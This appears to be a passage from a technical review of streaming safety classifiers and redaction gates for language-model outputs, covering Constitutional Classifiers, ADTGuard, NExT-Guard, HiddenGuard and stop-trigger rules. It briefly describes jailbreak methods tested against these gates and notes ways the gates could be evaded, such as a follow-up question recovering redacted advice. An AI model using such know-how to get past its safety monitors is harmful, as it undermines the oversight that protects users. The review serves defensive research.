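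The mean has the opposite weakness. Suppose a 400-token response contains three harmful tokens, and the gate correctly scores them at 4 and the rest at −4. The mean is −3.94, or a 2% probability of harm. To reduce the loss, the gate would have to raise its scores on harmless tokens. Even so, *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of detecting sounds in recordings, cites earlier work in which the mean did better than the maximum.

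Developers can also let the gate learn the weights, as *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes a guard for models that handle images and text. The guard uses learned weights and counts a response as harmful only if enough of its tokens show signs of harm. The usual form of learned weighting compares every token with the whole response, so it can't produce the same score while the response is still being written.

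### Anthropic's per-token predictions

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a streaming classifier from labels on whole outputs. They wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, called a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. This partly answers the complaint about changing policies, because developers can edit the list and generate new data without labeling any tokens.

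The classifier is a language model with a linear head that predicts, after every token, whether the full output will be harmful. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy at every position, plus a next-token-prediction term that keeps the model from drifting too far. The simplest version compares the prediction at each position directly with the output's label. The classifier therefore learns to estimate the probability that the full output will be harmful. If 30% of the outputs that begin in a certain way are harmful, the best score for that beginning is 0.3.

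The other version replaces the score at each position with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a stopped response stays stopped. It also penalises false alarms heavily. If the classifier wrongly gives token 50 of a harmless 400-token output a high score, all 351 positions from there on count as wrong. But the gradient reaches only the highest-scoring token, which can destabilise training. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the direct scores and shift gradually to the running maximum, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

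An early prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. That version covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. All these figures include a separate classifier for prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the per-token training.

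### Smoothing the scores

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced much of this system with a linear probe on the generator's hidden states at all layers. Each training example is a prompt and its response, with one label for the whole exchange. Training averages the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens to give $\bar z_t$, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

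The loss at each position is then weighted by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \sigma(\bar z_t))$, with $w_t = \dfrac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $y$ is the exchange's label, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This method weights the losses, unlike softmax pooling, which weights the scores.

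Cunningham and colleagues justify the weights with an example of two responses that share a harmless opening, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 0.5, because the same text appears once with each label. With the weights and $\tau = 1$, a position scored −4 counts only about 0.03% as much as one scored 4. The probe can therefore score the opening low while adding almost nothing to the loss, provided that it scores the harmful part high. It can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low, because the weights always add up to one.

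The weights also increase the penalty for false alarms in harmless responses. Ignoring the smoothing, if one of 400 positions scores 4 and the rest score −4, the false alarm adds about 3.5 to the loss with the weights, compared with about 0.01 in a plain average.

In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the two running-maximum losses from the 2025 paper. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows made the probe worse.

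The production system runs the probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores. The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs and shows compute use relative to the 2025 design, which is set to 100.

| System | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
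| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe's clear advantage is therefore that it takes less compute. It isn't accurate enough to make every decision alone at this setting, since it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, roughly 110 times the share that the system finally refused. They also report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

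*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such false alarms to the loss. Maximum and softmax weighting both reward a probe for finding a few decisive tokens, and technical terms are easy to find. The paper's method averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and in harmless exchanges it also penalises scores that vary sharply. On weapons-related data, the paper reports a 35.55% gain in detection at a false positive rate of 1%. On more general data, its main measure improved by only 0.3% to 1.1% over Anthropic's probe. The eight windows may also provide less independent evidence than eight separate windows would, because a single token with an extreme score lies in 16 overlapping windows and could account for all eight.

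### Letting the gate revise its targets

Some methods turn the response label into a different target for each token. Kelp's loss pushes predictions for the last few tokens of a response towards the response's label and predictions for the first few towards harmless. This works if harm builds up over a response, but if a response begins with harmful advice such as "Double the dose", the loss trains the gate to score that advice as harmless.

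Wei and colleagues let the gate estimate where the harm begins. In the first pass over the data, every token in a harmful response has a target of 1. In later passes, the target is

$q_t = \beta + (1 - \beta)c_t$

where $c_t$ is the share of the total rise in the gate's previous scores that had occurred by token $t$. Over five passes, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0. Suppose the gate's previous scores for "Double the dose tonight" were 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, starting from zero. The score rose by 0.3 at "double" and by 0.6 at "dose", so $c_t$ is 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the targets are 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 1. Tokens in harmless responses always have a target of 0.

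On the S-Eval part of StreamGuardBench, keeping the copied labels throughout gave 137 false positives and 10 false negatives. Revising them gave 38 false positives and 31 false negatives, and raised streaming F1 from 87.7 to 93.6. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 in both cases, although a gate trained on copied labels tends to score harmless openings too high. A higher threshold might have removed some of the same false positives, with a similar increase in false negatives. They also ran each version with only one random seed.

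ADTGuard's results suggest that response labels can be enough to train a gate that stops responses. With Qwen3-8B Base as the generator, its streaming F1 was higher than that of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on four of five datasets, mostly by small margins. Its advantage over Kelp is harder to judge because Kelp's reported scores differ. On the WildGuard part of StreamGuardBench, Wei and colleagues report 85.9 for ADTGuard and 60.1 for Kelp, but Kelp's developers reported 83 with the closely related Qwen3-8B. ADTGuard's revised targets never decrease during a response, so they can't teach a redacting gate where the harm ends.

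### NExT-Guard

NExT-Guard doesn't train a classifier on tokens at all. It looks for signs of harm that a guard trained on whole responses already computes, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero:

$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$

The first matrix computes the features, TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and the second matrix rebuilds the hidden state. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, which requires text but no safety labels. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something fairly specific. One might respond to medicine doses and another to threats.

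Fang and colleagues select and use the features as follows:

1. They run safe and unsafe exchanges through the guard and record each feature's highest value in each exchange.
2. For each feature $j$, they compute $s_j = (\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})/(\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}})$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those highest values.
3. They keep the features with the highest $s_j$, typically 32.
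4. At each new token, they multiply each selected feature's current value by $s_j$ and add up the results. The response stops if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a feature averages 3 in unsafe exchanges and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Its $s_j$ is (3 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 1.67. If the feature's value at the token "dose" is 2, it adds 3.33 to that token's score.

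Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, and developers can choose new features without retraining the guard or the autoencoder. But both networks must be trained first, and the selection step uses response labels. In the main experiments, the guard was the 8-billion-parameter generative version of Qwen3Guard, so running it alongside a generator of the same size would roughly double the computation. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, with F1 scores of about 80 to 85. A service that uses such a model as its generator could presumably avoid running a separate guard.

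The table gives F1 on harmful responses.

| Gate | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| NExT-Guard, supervised variant | 83.3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

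NExT-Guard's 7.3-point lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets it averages 82.1, compared with 83.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard and 82.8 for Kelp. The older gates score very low on SafeRLHF, probably because they apply a narrower definition of harm than the dataset does. Fang and colleagues took their selection data from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was among them, part of NExT-Guard's lead comes from having had a chance to learn that dataset's definition.

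Fang and colleagues also compared where the gates stopped with where harm began in 300 responses. The harmful parts of these responses were easy to locate, and human annotators marked the unsafe tokens. NExT-Guard's stopping points had a similar distribution to the true starting points of harm, while the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop too early. This supports the claim that the older gates stop too soon, but the distributions could be similar even if many of NExT-Guard's individual stops were wrong.

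The supervised variant scored lower than the simple weighted sum, averaging 82.0 against 84.3 on responses and 90.4 against 90.8 on prompts. To train it, Fang and colleagues chose the three features that best predicted response labels and marked a token in an unsafe response as unsafe if any of them was active on it. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict these marks from 10,000 features. They attribute the result to the variant's preliminary design, which treats each token in isolation, and suggest adding information from neighbouring tokens.

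The labels may be a better explanation. A classifier trained to reproduce the behaviour of three features is unlikely to become much better than those features. Nobody in this comparison had accurate token labels, so we can infer little from the result about how a gate would perform with them.

### Learning actions from a reward

All these methods teach a gate to score tokens, and a separate trigger rule turns the scores into actions. Reinforcement learning can instead train the choice of action directly. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for problem solving. A small network reads features of a frozen generator's hidden state and chooses one of four temperatures before each token. Temperature divides the logits, so a low value favours the most likely tokens and a high value makes the choice more random. If one token is 1.33 times as likely as another,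 a temperature of 0.5 makes it 1.78 times as likely.

The network learns only from whether the final answer is correct. Its training method, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\right]$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability of choosing temperature $a_t$ in state $x_t$. After a better-than-usual answer, every choice made along the way becomes more likely. As with mean pooling, each choice gets the same credit, and the useful ones stand out only over many attempts.

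On the MATH benchmark, always taking the most likely token solved 71.3% of problems. The learned policy solved 78.0%, or 80.8% when it was also given the number of tokens left. A version given only the generator's uncertainty about the next token solved 72.0%, so the hidden state seems to contain useful information beyond that uncertainty. The size of the gain is surprising because, elsewhere in the paper, the best fixed setting solved only 76.7% of MATH problems with eight attempts at each, fewer than the learned policy solved with one.

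The experiment shows that a policy can learn actions for individual tokens without labels for them. In principle, a moderation gate could learn the same way to keep, redact or stop, if it were rewarded for final text that is both safe and useful. But Su and colleagues didn't test moderation, and changing the temperature affects how random the next token is without removing anything harmful.

Moderation would also be harder to learn because a gate's reward would probably come from another model that makes mistakes, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer. If the reward measured only safety, the gate could be rewarded for stopping every response at the first token.

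Su and colleagues also needed two adjustments to make training stable, and neither carries over easily to moderation. They removed problems that rarely produced a useful reward, but in ordinary traffic most responses are harmless, and a gate would learn little about harm from them. They also ignored tokens to which the generator gave a probability above 0.95. But a redacting gate has to learn to hide "dose" after "double the", and the generator could easily give that token a probability above 0.95.

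## How does a gate redact single tokens?

HiddenGuard hides individual tokens of a response and leaves the rest readable. Mei and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published it at the ACL conference in 2026. An activator scores the text so far, and a router scores the current token. HiddenGuard redacts the token only if both scores exceed their thresholds. This is meant to account for context, so that someone who asks for a "killer" slideshow that will "knock the audience dead" still gets a complete answer.

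### The activator

Both components read the generator's hidden states at layer 30, while the generator's own weights stay fixed. Mei and colleagues tested HiddenGuard on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which all have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For a hidden state $h$, the activator computes

$s = \sigma(v^\top B A h)$

Here $A$ is a 64 × 4,096 matrix that compresses the state to 64 numbers, $B$ is a 4,096 × 64 matrix that expands it back to 4,096, and $v$ is a vector of learned weights. The number 64 is called the rank. Developers normally use such pairs of small matrices, known as LoRA, to fine-tune a model with less compute by adding $BA$ to its weights. HiddenGuard uses the matrices only to compute a score. Together, $A$, $B$ and $v$ have about 528,000 parameters.

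According to its formula, the activator is a linear probe. After training, $v^\top BA$ is a single vector of 4,096 fixed weights, so the activator can't detect anything that a probe with 4,096 weights couldn't. The actual program may differ from the formula, because the pseudocode adds $BA$ to the generator's weights before computing the hidden state in training, and leaves $BA$ out of the score during generation.

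Three losses train the activator. The first penalises $BAh$ for pointing in the same direction as $h$ when the text is harmful, and the second penalises it for differing from $h$ when the text is harmless. (The printed equations mix harmful and harmless inputs, probably by mistake.) Both losses follow circuit breakers, an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to write something harmful. The third loss, binary cross-entropy on the activator's score, trains $v$.

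### The router

The router scores token $i$ from a window of hidden states:

$r_i = \sigma(R(h_{i-k}, \ldots, h_i, \ldots, h_{i+k}))$

$R$ is a transformer encoder with one layer, two attention heads and a feedforward size of 512. It keeps the generator's width of 4,096, and a standard layer of that shape has about 71 million parameters, roughly 1% of the generator's size but 135 times the activator's. Mei and colleagues trained the router with focal loss on HiddenGuard's token labels. They report only 150 training steps with a batch size of 8, which covers 1,200 of the 7,988 training entries, or 4,800 if each of their four graphics processors handled its own batch. More training might therefore improve the results.

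HiddenGuard redacts token $i$ if $s > \tau$ and $r_i > \xi$, and otherwise keeps it. Mei and colleagues also define a combined score, $s \cdot r_i$, and write that HiddenGuard bases its decisions on it, but their decision rule compares $r_i$ alone with $\xi$. For example, if $s$ is 0.8, $r_i$ is 0.6 and both thresholds are 0.5, their rule redacts the token, but a rule that compared the combined score of 0.48 with $\xi$ would keep it.

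### Ten tokens through the loop

During generation, HiddenGuard repeats these steps:

1. Compute the activator's score $s$ from the text so far.
2. Take the generator's most probable next token.
3. If $s$ is at most $\tau$, print the token without running the router.
4. If $s$ is above $\tau$, run the router. Print a marker if $r_i$ is above $\xi$, and the token if it isn't.
5. Add the original token to the generator's context, whatever the reader saw.

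Suppose the generator writes "If pain returns early, double the dose and drink water", with one token per word. The scores below are invented. Both thresholds are set to 0.5 because Mei and colleagues don't report theirs.

| Token | Activator $s$ | Router $r_i$ | Reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.05 | not run | If |
| pain | 0.08 | not run | pain |
| returns | 0.12 | not run | returns |
| early, | 0.30 | not run | early, |
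| double | 0.55 | 0.85 | [REDACTED] |
| the | 0.80 | 0.65 | [REDACTED] |
| dose | 0.90 | 0.95 | [REDACTED] |
| and | 0.95 | 0.20 | and |
| drink | 0.93 | 0.10 | drink |
| water | 0.92 | 0.05 | water |

The activator's score for "double" depends only on "If pain returns early," because the loop computes the score before choosing the next token. To hide the first harmful word, the activator has to score above its threshold before the generator has written anything harmful. If the score were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the reader would see "double" followed by two markers and could easily guess the rest.

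Firing too early does much less harm than firing too late. If the activator had scored 0.9 from the first word, the router would also have run on "If" and "pain", and would presumably have kept them. The activator mainly saves computation on harmless responses and stops the router from redacting words in them. A fairly low $\tau$ keeps most of these benefits and makes late firing less likely.

### Redaction changes only the display

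After these ten tokens, the generator's context contains the full sentence, including "double the dose". The generator writes exactly what it would have written without HiddenGuard, and the reader sees that text with some tokens covered. A wrong redaction hides a word from the reader but can't change the rest of the answer. The activator also still receives the original words, so its score stays high while the harm continues. If the context contained markers instead, the activator would no longer receive the words that triggered it.

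The disadvantage is that the generator can keep using the text that HiddenGuard redacts. HiddenGuard has to catch each later repetition or explanation separately, and some contain nothing to redact. Suppose a service stores the original answer in the conversation history and the user asks, "Did you tell me to take more than usual?" The generator can truthfully answer "Yes", a harmless token in itself. The service could store the redacted answer instead, but the generator would then have to continue the conversation from a text full of redaction markers.

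Because HiddenGuard does not change the generator, the tests of general ability, MMLU-Pro and MT-Bench, also give some indication of wrong redactions. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench rates answers to open-ended requests.

| Generator | MMLU-Pro without HiddenGuard | MMLU-Pro with it | MT-Bench without HiddenGuard | MT-Bench with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
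| Llama 3 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Mistral | 30.9 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Mei and colleagues describe the losses as marginal. But if the generator's text is unchanged, every lost point should come from a redaction marker in an answer that was previously correct, unless the two runs differed in some other way. On Llama 3, the drop of 1.4 points is about 3.4% of the correct answers. The share of answers with a wrong redaction could be higher, because redacting a word in the explanation needn't change the score. Mei and colleagues nevertheless claim redaction "without loss in capability" in their abstract in the ACL proceedings.

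### The delay missing from the loop

The router's window includes $k$ tokens after the one it scores, but the loop prints each token or marker as soon as the generator has chosen the token, before the later ones exist. The token's own hidden state doesn't exist yet either, because the generator computes it only when it processes the token in the next step. For example, the state that led to "double" reflects only "If pain returns early," and not "double" itself.

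To match the formula, HiddenGuard would have to hold back each token for $k + 1$ steps. Mei and colleagues give no value for $k$. With $k = 5$ and a generator that takes 22 milliseconds per token, as Qwen3-8B did in the Kelp test, the delay would be about 0.13 seconds, which few readers would notice. The delay would allow the router to distinguish "double the dose" from "double-check the label".

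*SentGuard* explicitly delays the display. It shows only sentences that the guard has already checked, while the generator writes the next one. HiddenGuard could do the same with a much shorter buffer.

The test entries are finished texts, so the router could use later tokens in them. Without a buffer, it would have only earlier tokens, and its accuracy could be lower than the reported figures. Mei and colleagues don't report redaction accuracy with later tokens removed.

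### How well it finds harmful spans

Mei and colleagues measure redaction with pass@n%, which counts a harmful span as redacted if HiddenGuard hides at least n% of the span's tokens. They report results at 100%, which requires hiding every token, and at 90%, the level their volunteers considered sufficient.

| Generator | Precision, 100% rule | Recall, 100% rule | F1, 100% rule | Precision, 90% rule | Recall, 90% rule | F1, 90% rule |
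|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.929 | 0.901 |
| Mistral | 0.930 | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.963 |

Mistral's printed F1 of 0.849 under the 100% rule must be wrong, because F1 can't be lower than both precision and recall. The printed precision and recall give 0.898. Mei and colleagues cite Mistral's rise in F1 as a sign that the router can detect subtle harm, but the corrected value reduces that rise from 0.114 to 0.065. The headline claim of an F1 over 90%, in both the preprint and the ACL abstract, depends on the 90% rule. No generator reaches 0.90 under the 100% rule, which requires every harmful token to be removed.

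The two rules differ only for spans of ten tokens or more, because leaving one token visible in a shorter span hides less than 90% of it. If recall is the share of spans that pass, the gap between the two recall figures is the share that pass with at least one token still readable. That share is 4.6% on Llama 2, 6.3% on Llama 3 and 10.2% on Mistral.

A span can pass the 90% rule even if the visible tokens are the harmful ones. Suppose an annotator marks this 20-word advice as one span: "If the pain is still bad after one hour, you can simply go ahead and take twice the normal dose." A gate that hides everything except "twice" and "dose" has redacted 18 of 20 tokens, so the span passes, but the two visible words still give away the dangerous advice. A gate that hides only "take twice the normal dose" removes the danger but covers just 5 of 20 tokens, so the span fails.

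*RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive information from documents, avoids this problem by scoring which sensitive facts remain in the text. It also compares masking single words with having a language model rewrite the passage. A similar test for HiddenGuard would check whether a reader could still work out the harmful instruction. Counting the harmless words that HiddenGuard redacts would also help, since Mei and colleagues don't explain what they count as a false positive in their precision figures.

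### What the activator's accuracy measures

The activator's reported accuracy is 99.97% to 99.99%, depending on the generator. Mei and colleagues count the activator as successful if it fires within the first 10% of the harmful tokens, so in a passage with 200 harmful tokens, up to 20 could appear on the screen without lowering the accuracy. It's unclear what the percentages are based on, because the harmful test set has 999 entries and a single error would reduce accuracy to 99.90%. The researchers may have counted tokens or used additional texts.

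Such high accuracy may partly reflect an easy test. The harmful and harmless entries came from different sources, so the activator could learn differences in topic and style as well as harm. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) cut a hidden-state probe's false positive rate from 80–100% to near zero by training it on more varied harmless text. HiddenGuard's harmless data includes examples designed to provoke exaggerated refusals, which should help, but Mei and colleagues report no false positive rate on such requests.

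An activator like this may also be unable to judge context. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) asks whether hidden-state probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones with closely matched wording, and calls the probes "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". This may also apply to the activator, which is described as such a probe. The router could do better because it compares neighbouring tokens, but this would have to be tested on matched harmful and harmless responses.

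### Resistance to attacks

Mei and colleagues also tested whether HiddenGuard stops jailbreaks. They used the 200 requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, on which attacks had succeeded most often. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Each "before" figure is for a generator with only its own refusal training.

| Generator | Direct request | GCG | PEZ | TAP-Transfer | PAIR |
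|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 10.2 | 33.8 | 37.3 | 12.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 2, with HiddenGuard | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3, before | 13.4 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 11.6 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3, with HiddenGuard | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Mistral, before | 60.1 | 71.6 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral, with HiddenGuard | 15.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

GCG and PEZ add an optimised string of tokens to the prompt. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt until it works, and TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that a similar process developed against GPT-4. These attacks are all designed to make the generator comply, not to make harmful text get low scores from the activator or the router, so the results are weak evidence of how HiddenGuard would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

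On Llama 3, HiddenGuard lowers attack success rates from 11.6–40.0% with refusal training alone to 0.9–6.8%. On Mistral with HiddenGuard, asking directly for harmful content succeeds 15.2% of the time, more than twice as often as any of the elaborate attacks. This is puzzling, because a gate that reads the response should be little affected by how the user obtained it. Perhaps the attacks produce more typical harmful answers, which resemble the training data, but Mei and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

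The comparison also doesn't show whether HiddenGuard is better than other gates, because the table doesn't include any others. Any reasonable gate would probably improve on an ungated generator, and one that hid every token would reduce attack success to zero. A useful comparison would run several gates on the same responses and measure both how much harm remains and how much harmless text each gate hides.

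HiddenGuard can now be compared with other detectors that read hidden states. Xuan and colleagues report that ShieldHead, which also classifies tokens from a frozen generator's hidden states, takes less than a millisecond. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), published in the same ACL volume as HiddenGuard, compares a hidden-state detector with open guard models on several benchmarks. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another hidden-state gate has a false positive rate below 1.5% and takes 5.2 milliseconds per token. The HiddenGuard preprint reports neither a false positive rate nor a time per token. Later papers such as *AERIC* cite HiddenGuard, but no independent team seems to have published a replication.

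### The ablation doesn't fit the formula

To find out whether HiddenGuard needs both components, Mei and colleagues removed each in turn and also tried replacing each with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler neural network. This is the most natural reading of the terse labels in their table. The full system's scores match the Llama 3 results under the 100% rule.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
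|---|---|---|---|
| Full HiddenGuard | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MLP as activator | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| No activator | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MLP as router | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| No router | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The F1 for the MLP activator is another slip, since its precision and recall give 0.76. The drop in recall when either component is removed is a more serious problem. HiddenGuard redacts a token only if both the activator's and the router's scores pass. Removing the activator and changing nothing else would therefore keep every existing redaction and probably add more, so recall could not fall, yet it fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Removing the router should likewise hide everything after the activator fires, which would raise recall and lower precision, but recall fell to 0.76.

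The researchers must therefore have changed something else, such as the thresholds or the training. Without knowing what, we can't attribute the lower scores to the missing component. Using two components is still reasonable. When Mei and colleagues plotted the activator's representations of tokens from 200 samples, harmful and harmless tokens overlapped heavily, which suggests that the activator couldn't choose tokens well on its own. The router's representations of 200 jailbreak responses formed two clear clusters, but those responses had no labels, so the plot doesn't show that one cluster was harmful and the other harmless.

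### What the theorems assume

The preprint also offers mathematical arguments for redaction. According to the first theorem, training a whole model for safety makes its answers to some harmless prompts less useful. The proof assumes that safety and usefulness conflict on at least one harmless prompt. At the optimum, the gradient averaged over all prompts is zero, and the proof takes it to be zero for that one prompt too. This doesn't follow, because gradients for different prompts can cancel out.

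The second theorem compares how much information about the harmless tokens, $S$, survives in HiddenGuard's output and in the output of a model with global safety training:

$I(S; O_{\text{HiddenGuard}}) \geq I(S; O_{\text{global}}) - \epsilon$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The proof assumes that HiddenGuard changes only harmful tokens, which rules out false positives. It also relies on the data processing inequality, which says that processing an output can't add information about its source. The proof applies this inequality to the step that turns the global model's output into HiddenGuard's, but that gives an upper bound on the information HiddenGuard preserves, and the theorem needs a lower bound.

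According to the third theorem, HiddenGuard's trade-off between safety and usefulness is optimal, meaning no other moderation strategy could improve one without worsening the other. The theorem assumes that HiddenGuard classifies harmful tokens perfectly, but the measured F1 under the 100% rule is 0.86 to 0.90. The preprint does not prove the theorem, and the argument printed after it concerns the activator's first loss.

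Even a perfect classifier wouldn't make redaction optimal in general. Replacing "double the dose" with "ask a pharmacist" would be just as safe as showing three redaction markers, and more useful to the reader. The claim is more plausible if the only choice is which tokens to hide, but then it follows almost entirely from the assumption of perfect classification. It also assumes that harm can be traced to particular tokens, which isn't true in the earlier example of the two paracetamol sentences.

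## When should a gate stop the response?

A gate that rarely misjudges a token can still stop far too many harmless responses, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a gate wrongly flags each harmless token with probability $p = 0.001$, and its errors are independent. The probability of exactly $j$ false flags in $n$ tokens is

$\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$

For a harmless 500-token response, this gives a 60.6% chance of no flags, 30.3% of one and 7.6% of two. A rule that stops at the first flag therefore stops 39% of harmless responses of this length. Requiring two flags reduces this to 9%, and three to 1.4%. To stop only 1% of these responses at the first flag, the gate could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000.

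Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their prefix. Suppose the gate still flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, but always in bursts of five. The table shows the share of harmless responses that each rule stops. It ignores bursts cut off by the end of the response.

| Flags needed | Independent errors, 500 tokens | Independent errors, 2,000 tokens | Bursts of five, 500 tokens |
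|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% | 9.5% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

When false flags come in bursts, the same number of errors falls in fewer responses, so a one-flag rule stops fewer harmless ones. But requiring a second or third flag then helps little, because a single burst can supply them all. Errors can also be correlated across a whole response. If a gate flags 10% of the tokens in 1% of harmless responses and none in the rest, its overall error rate is again 0.1%. A 500-token response in that 1% gets about 50 flags, so even a rule that requires ten will stop nearly every such response.

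Lenin and colleagues, who built HaloGuard, describe two kinds of false positives. Some come from a single word, such as "coke" for the drink or "kill" in "kill the lights", and requiring a second flag before stopping the response should remove many of these. Others come from the topic or the prompt, as when a nurse asks about overdose thresholds. Those flags continue through the answer, so the gate would still stop it, and the same users would repeatedly lose their answers.

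### Waiting for *k* flags

The Streaming Content Monitor, trained on token and response labels together, uses what Li and colleagues call delay-*k* detection. It stops at the first token $i$ for which

$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}[c_j \geq \theta] \geq k$

where $c_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. The flagged tokens needn't be next to each other, and the count never goes down. As $k$ rises from 1 to 10, precision on harmful responses climbs from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for filtering content for children and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users.

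Combined with FineHarm's class sizes, these figures give rough error rates. At $k = 1$, the monitor stops about 15% of benign responses and misses 1% of harmful ones. At $k = 10$, it stops about 1.5% and misses 9%. The higher setting looks much better for ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer than in FineHarm. If 1% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of stops would be correct at $k = 1$ and 39% at $k = 10$.

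The monitor's errors also appear strongly correlated. If they were independent, a 15% rate of wrong stops at $k = 1$ would imply about 1.2% at $k = 2$ and practically none at $k = 10$. The actual rate at $k = 10$ is still about 1.5%. Some of those responses may be harmful but mislabeled, but each of the rest must contain many false flags.

In the main experiments, with $k = 4$, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a reader would see roughly 0.18 × 416, or 75 words, before the stop. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages and treats a share of tokens as a share of words. It is probably somewhat high, since a rule with a fixed $k$ tends to stop long responses at a smaller fraction of their length.

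Those 75 words aren't necessarily harmful. If the monitor flagged every harmful token and no others, only four of the tokens before the stop would be harmful. Fang and colleagues observed that the monitor tends to stop too early. Stopping too early also lowers the exposure figure without preventing any more harm.

### Other trigger rules

Requiring consecutive flags is stricter than counting flags anywhere in the response. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of two in a row in 500 tokens is about 0.05%, compared with 9% for two anywhere. A moving average combines the current score with earlier ones. For example, $m_t = 0.3s_t + 0.7m_{t-1}$ gives the newest score $s_t$ a weight of 0.3 and gives older scores progressively less weight. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores in a similar way.

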